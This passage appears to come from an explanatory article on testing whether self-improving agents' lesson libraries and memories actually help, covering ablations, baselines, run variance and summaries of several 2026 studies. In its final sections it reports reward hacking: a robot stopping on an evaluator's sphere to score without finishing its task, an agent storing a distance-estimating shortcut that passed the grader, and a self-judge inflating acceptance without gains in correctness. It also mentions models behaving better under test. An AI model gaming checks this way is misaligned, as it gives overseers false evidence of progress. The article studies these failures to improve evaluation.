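| 100 | −1.72 standard errors | −0.086 |

With monthly reviews and a useful life of ten months, λ is 10. An estimate of −0.03 from 25 firings would then be too weak to justify deleting a lesson.

Behnam and Wang tested the rule with λ = 10 on stored memories from long conversations. With the rule, 6 memories that the agent needed were lost, compared with 27 without it. Part of the improvement came from deleting fewer memories, but the loss rate also fell, from 9.0 needed memories per 100 deletions to 5.2.

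The rule still relies on an estimate of U, and for a safety lesson the log contains almost no information about the main benefit. The rule of three can supply a limit instead. Let c be the lesson's cost per firing and D the damage from one harmful session, both in units of reward. If n eligible sessions without the lesson have all been harmless, the lesson can plausibly prevent harm in at most 3/n of its sessions. The agent can then delete it if

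3D/n < c, or n > 3D/c

Suppose the extra step lowers reward by 0.01 per session, and one accident destroys a day's work, worth 25 units (50 sessions at 0.50 each). The lesson is worth keeping if it prevents at least one accident per 2,500 sessions in which it applies. Ruling out an accident rate that high requires 7,500 such sessions without the lesson and without an accident, which would take the example agent more than eight years. Archiving the deleted lesson doesn't relax this standard much, because restoring it after an accident won't recover the lost work.

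Staged tests make the requirement feasible. If the dangerous situation arises in 4% of matching sessions, 300 staged runs without the lesson that end without harm give the same upper limit on the rate of harm as 7,500 such ordinary sessions. A new model that no longer makes the mistake could pass the tests in about a week, provided they are realistic enough that it doesn't behave better in them than in real work.

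## Testing whether the whole loop improves the agent

An agent can have many lessons with good scores and still do no better than it would without the library. Suppose one lesson in the invented library is to write the plan in a file, and another is to consult that file before each step. Following both takes a little time, and following only one causes confusion.

| Lessons in the prompt | Average reward |
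|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Only one of them | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.48 |

The agent would earn 0.02 more reward with both lessons removed, but measuring each lesson's effect separately makes both look valuable. In an ablation, removing either one alone lowers the reward by 0.08. Withholding each at random in 10% of sessions also gives each a positive effect, of about 0.06 (0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.10), because a lesson raises the reward by 0.08 in the 90% of sessions where the other is present and lowers it by 0.10 in the rest.

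Lessons can also hurt performance as a group. If any block of lessons in the prompt distracts the model a little, removing one lesson out of eight leaves most of that distraction in place, so the distraction barely affects any single lesson's score. And if the agent chose its lessons by their scores, luck has inflated those scores.

A lesson's value also depends on the rest of the agent. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5.5 filter the skills that an agent wrote for itself in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Filtering raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that relied on stored skills. But adding the filtered skills to another agent, which writes fresh guidance for each task, lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. The test was small, and the paper reports no margins of error.

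### Why an average lift can't answer the question

Bob's dashboard summarizes the library by the average lift of its lessons. When the average was +0.002, the dashboard displayed a warning that the lessons had become less effective. Bob then excluded the lessons labelled as confounded, which raised the average to +0.060, and concluded that the system "was always net-helpful".

Neither number supports a verdict. Even if no lift were confounded, both averages would be unreliable, because they count each lesson once, however often it fires. Suppose nine lessons each add 0.10 but fire in 1% of sessions, while a tenth subtracts 0.05 and fires in 60%. The average effect of the ten is +0.085. If the effects add up, the library changes the average reward by

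9 × 0.01 × 0.10 − 0.60 × 0.05 = −0.021

With all the signs reversed, the average effect would be −0.085, although the library would raise rewards by 0.021.

Withholding the whole library from randomly chosen sessions directly tests whether the loop improves the agent. If the invented agent did this in 10% of sessions for a month, keeping only the safety lessons in those sessions, it would have 150 sessions without the library and 1,350 with it. The estimated difference between the two groups would have a standard error of 0.022, enough to detect a total effect of 0.06 with 80% power. This is much faster than testing one lesson because every session is eligible. Bob's replay of 32 scenarios with all lessons and with none was a test of this kind, but it was far too small.

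### What to compare the learning agent with

That test shows whether the current library helps, but not whether the learning loop deserves the credit. A person may have written the best lessons before the loop started. A fuller test therefore compares the learning agent with several others:

| Comparison agent | What the learning agent shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| No library | Lessons help |
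| The starting library, frozen | Learning improves on the starting lessons |
| The same number of matching lessons, chosen at random | Choosing lessons by score helps |

All the agents being compared need the same model and the same budget, since a second attempt without lessons would also have fixed some of the errors that *Experience-Guided Behavior Adaptation for Large Language Models* reports as corrected. If the learning agent uses extra model calls to write lessons, the agent without a library should get those calls too, perhaps to check its answers.

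Another useful control is to run the same loop on shuffled rewards, so that any remaining gain can't come from the feedback. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate that a loop that tries 99 changes that make no difference, and accepts each one that beats the highest score so far, will accept 4.2 of them on average if the errors in the scores are independent. A list of accepted changes is therefore no evidence of improvement.

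Repeated runs of the frozen agent also measure how much the test results vary by chance, which a single run cannot do. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluation twice on an unchanged Qwen3 8B, with one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems. The model appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. On harder problems, they took 128 answers per problem in each evaluation. The model never solved 25 of these problems in the first evaluation but solved 7 of them in the second, each exactly once. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains, but over 110 such comparisons the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of unsolved problems.

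The test tasks must play no part in choosing the lessons, the loop's settings or the point at which it stops. The test's grader should also make different mistakes from the loop's grader. For a loop whose grader has a bias, Chen and colleagues show that on average

measured gain = true gain + λ × growth in the bias

where λ is the extent to which the test's grader shares the bias. If lessons about presentation add 0.05 to the loop's grades without improving the work, and λ is 0.5, the test will show a false gain of 0.025. The paper cites a study in which a model learned from its own judgments. The share of answers that its judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

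### Why a whole run is one observation

The hypothetical agent runs 1,500 sessions in a month, but they all share one library, so one lucky or unlucky lesson can affect hundreds of them. The sessions therefore don't count as 1,500 independent tests of the learning loop.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, give the example of a web-browsing agent that sometimes estimated a driving distance from the straight-line distance between two coordinates when a map site failed to load. The estimate was occasionally good enough to pass, so the agent stored the trick as a memory. The earlier in a run the agent stored it, the more often it retrieved it in later tasks.

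For a run of n sessions,

variance of the run's average reward = τ² + σ²/n

Here σ is the spread of rewards within a run, and τ is the spread between runs that comes from the agent learning different lessons. More sessions don't reduce τ.

Suppose τ is 0.02, and one month-long learning run beats a month without a library by 0.03. Treating the sessions as independent gives a standard error of 0.009, so the gain looks conclusive at more than three standard errors. Including τ raises the standard error to 0.022, which makes the gain only 1.4 standard errors. Five runs of each agent would reduce the standard error to 0.010. A single learning run isn't enough to estimate τ.

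An agent in daily use has only one history, and splitting its 50 daily sessions among five copies would make each copy learn more slowly. Repeated runs are easier on stored tasks. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on one pass through WebArena, a benchmark of 812 website tasks, using GPT-5-mini.

### What happened when the tasks were in a different order

Ye and colleagues retested two published memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful tasks and puts them all in the prompt. ReasoningBank stores insights from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones. They gave both methods the true result of each task, so grading errors can't explain the outcome. They completed three full runs in each condition.

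The benchmarks' usual task order tends to put easy tasks first. On some sets, an agent without memory completed about 75% of the early tasks but under 40% of those after the first 150. The researchers added two random orders. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Usual order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
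| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points with tasks in the usual order but lost an average of 4.5 across shuffled orders. The paper's abstract highlights this contrast. On VisualWebArena, however, which adds tasks involving images, ReasoningBank did slightly better after shuffling. Task order can determine whether a memory method appears to help, but starting with easy tasks isn't always necessary.

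Part of the damage came from advice the agent could not follow, such as using a programming interface when it had only a browser. Giving the memory writer the grading criteria, the browser's error messages and clearer instructions raised ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order from 49.8% to 52.7%, which was still below the score without memory.

Ye and colleagues also compared the spread of results across runs. Over 12 groups of tasks and two methods, memory increased the standard deviation in 17 of 24 cases, and by more than 50% in 11. But each standard deviation comes from three runs, so it is very uncertain. If memory made no difference, about 12 cases would show an increase by chance, and about 7 would show an increase of more than 50%. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 cases. The evidence that memory amplifies variation is therefore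 modest, but the variation is large with or without memory. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

The study also concludes that memory helps less when the agent is already strong. ReasoningBank reported that memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on most of WebArena from 46.7% to 53.9%. In the retest, the agent scored about 55% without memory and 1.5 points higher with it, a gain that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07).

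The extra experiments fit this explanation poorly. GPT-OSS-120B started much lower, at 40.6%, and still gained nothing in the usual order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.0 points in the retest, compared with the 7.2 reported earlier. Differences between the two set-ups, or luck in the earlier result, may explain much of the change.

### When extra bandits made an agent worse

In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that uses Thompson sampling. Their agent divides money among ten stocks, and a bandit with Beta posteriors chooses among five ways of retrieving the agent's memories. At intervals, a model writes an explanation of recent results, which the agent adds to its prompt. The agent learned from 140 hourly episodes. The researchers used 40 more for selection and tested the agent on the last 28 with learning switched off. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which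 is the average return divided by the volatility of returns, scaled to a year.

| Version | Sharpe ratio, mean of five runs |
|---|---|
| No memory | 1.35 |
| AEL without explanations | 1.68 |
| AEL with explanations from the wrong period | 1.54 |
| AEL | 2.13 |
| AEL plus a bandit for each tool | 0.43 |
| AEL plus evolving planners, chosen by another bandit | 0.41 |

The researchers attribute the two large drops to a lack of data, since there were only 208 episodes for up to 120 combinations of tool and stock. That is plausible, but the test can't establish it. With 1,008 trading periods in a year, a Sharpe ratio based on 28 of them has a standard error of about √(1008/28) = 6. Repeating the run with five random seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run traded in the same 28 periods. Comparisons between versions are more precise, since the same market moves affected them all, but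 they still cover only one short stretch of one market.

Even with the market fixed, AEL's lead over the agent without memory could be chance (p = 0.18), as could its lead over the version without explanations (p = 0.38). In an earlier version of the code, which had bugs in how it assigned credit, removing the tool bandit lowered the Sharpe ratio from 1.51 to 0.26, which made the bandit seem essential.

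Xu and colleagues also used recorded training rewards to check whether the bandit's choices mattered. Thompson sampling earned an average reward of 0.490, the same as rotating through the five retrieval methods, while always using short summaries earned 0.523. They argue that the bandit is mainly useful for trying out new retrieval methods that the model proposes.

A second benchmark, on routing support tickets, gives this argument some support. AEL routed 84.0% of tickets correctly, compared with 71.1% for Thompson sampling without explanations or new retrieval methods, a clear difference over five runs. But the researchers had designed the benchmark's last stage to require a retrieval method that was missing at the start. When they sorted newsgroup articles by topic, a task on which one method worked best throughout, the explanations and new methods made no difference.

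### Stored lessons against raw records

Wang and colleagues used a cleaner design for their main experiment. Agents worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested it on separate tasks. They ran this three times for each combination of three models and three benchmarks, which covered household tasks, shopping and elementary science.

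| What the agent kept | Average success after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons, with scoring and pruning | 46.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Raw records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Stored lessons did better than no memory in all nine combinations but worse than raw records in seven. Comparing the lessons only with no memory would have made them look like a success, while the paper's title alone would suggest that they made agents worse than having no memory. For an agent with a library, it is therefore worth also comparing against raw records of past sessions.

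AutoRefine, the version with scoring and pruning, resembles a library managed by a bandit. It scores each lesson by multiplying the success rate of the tasks that used it by a factor that grows with the number of uses. Every second round, it deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of lessons with at least three uses. It did worse than unpruned lessons in six of the nine combinations, but it also writes and retrieves lessons differently, so the scoring may not be the cause.

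The researchers suggest that deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. The lesson has already shaped the sessions in which it appeared, and the agent may write down the same mistake again when it learns from records of those sessions. Their evidence for this is only correlational, but they did show that storing guidance can do harm. When the agent kept its temporary guidance for later tasks, success fell by 3.3 to 28.0 points in all four combinations tested.

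The 59.9% may be somewhat too high. The researchers varied four of the method's settings, and in each case the default gave the best score on the test tasks. Changing one of them, the rate at which old results lose weight, from 0.998 to 0.990 lowered success on the household tasks from 96.0% to 87.3%, not far above the 84.4% for raw records. If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing such scores, they tuned the method on the same tasks they used to evaluate it.

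### How often researchers run these checks

Chen and colleagues examined 114 papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and report an experiment with a loop that changes an AI system. Ninety of the papers apply the label to their own system. A language model did most of the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers, 29 of which stayed in the study.

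| Reported in the paper | 90 papers | Sample with human coding |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks that played no part in selection | 60% | 41% |
| Comparison at an equal budget | 37% | 34% |
| Independent test of two or more complete runs | 22% | 14% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |

The right-hand column is more trustworthy, despite its size. The person and the language model disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. Agreement was good on simple items such as a paper's subject area, but weaker on several items about evidence. In a later round of coding, two sets of codes still agreed only moderately on whether papers reported any comparison that tested the improvement procedure, and whether its budget was matched (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

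The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and papers about recursive self-improvement may differ from those about lesson libraries. Still, in both columns, few researchers repeat the whole loop, and only 6 of the 90 papers included all three of repeated runs, an equal-budget comparison and tests at successive stages.

The audit also describes a robot-learning loop that accepted a change only after it passed replays, paired trials in new scenes and a separate task. Over 123 rounds the loop accepted many changes, but the robot never completed its target task. The evaluator counted an object as reached once the robot touched an imaginary sphere around it, and the robot had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.
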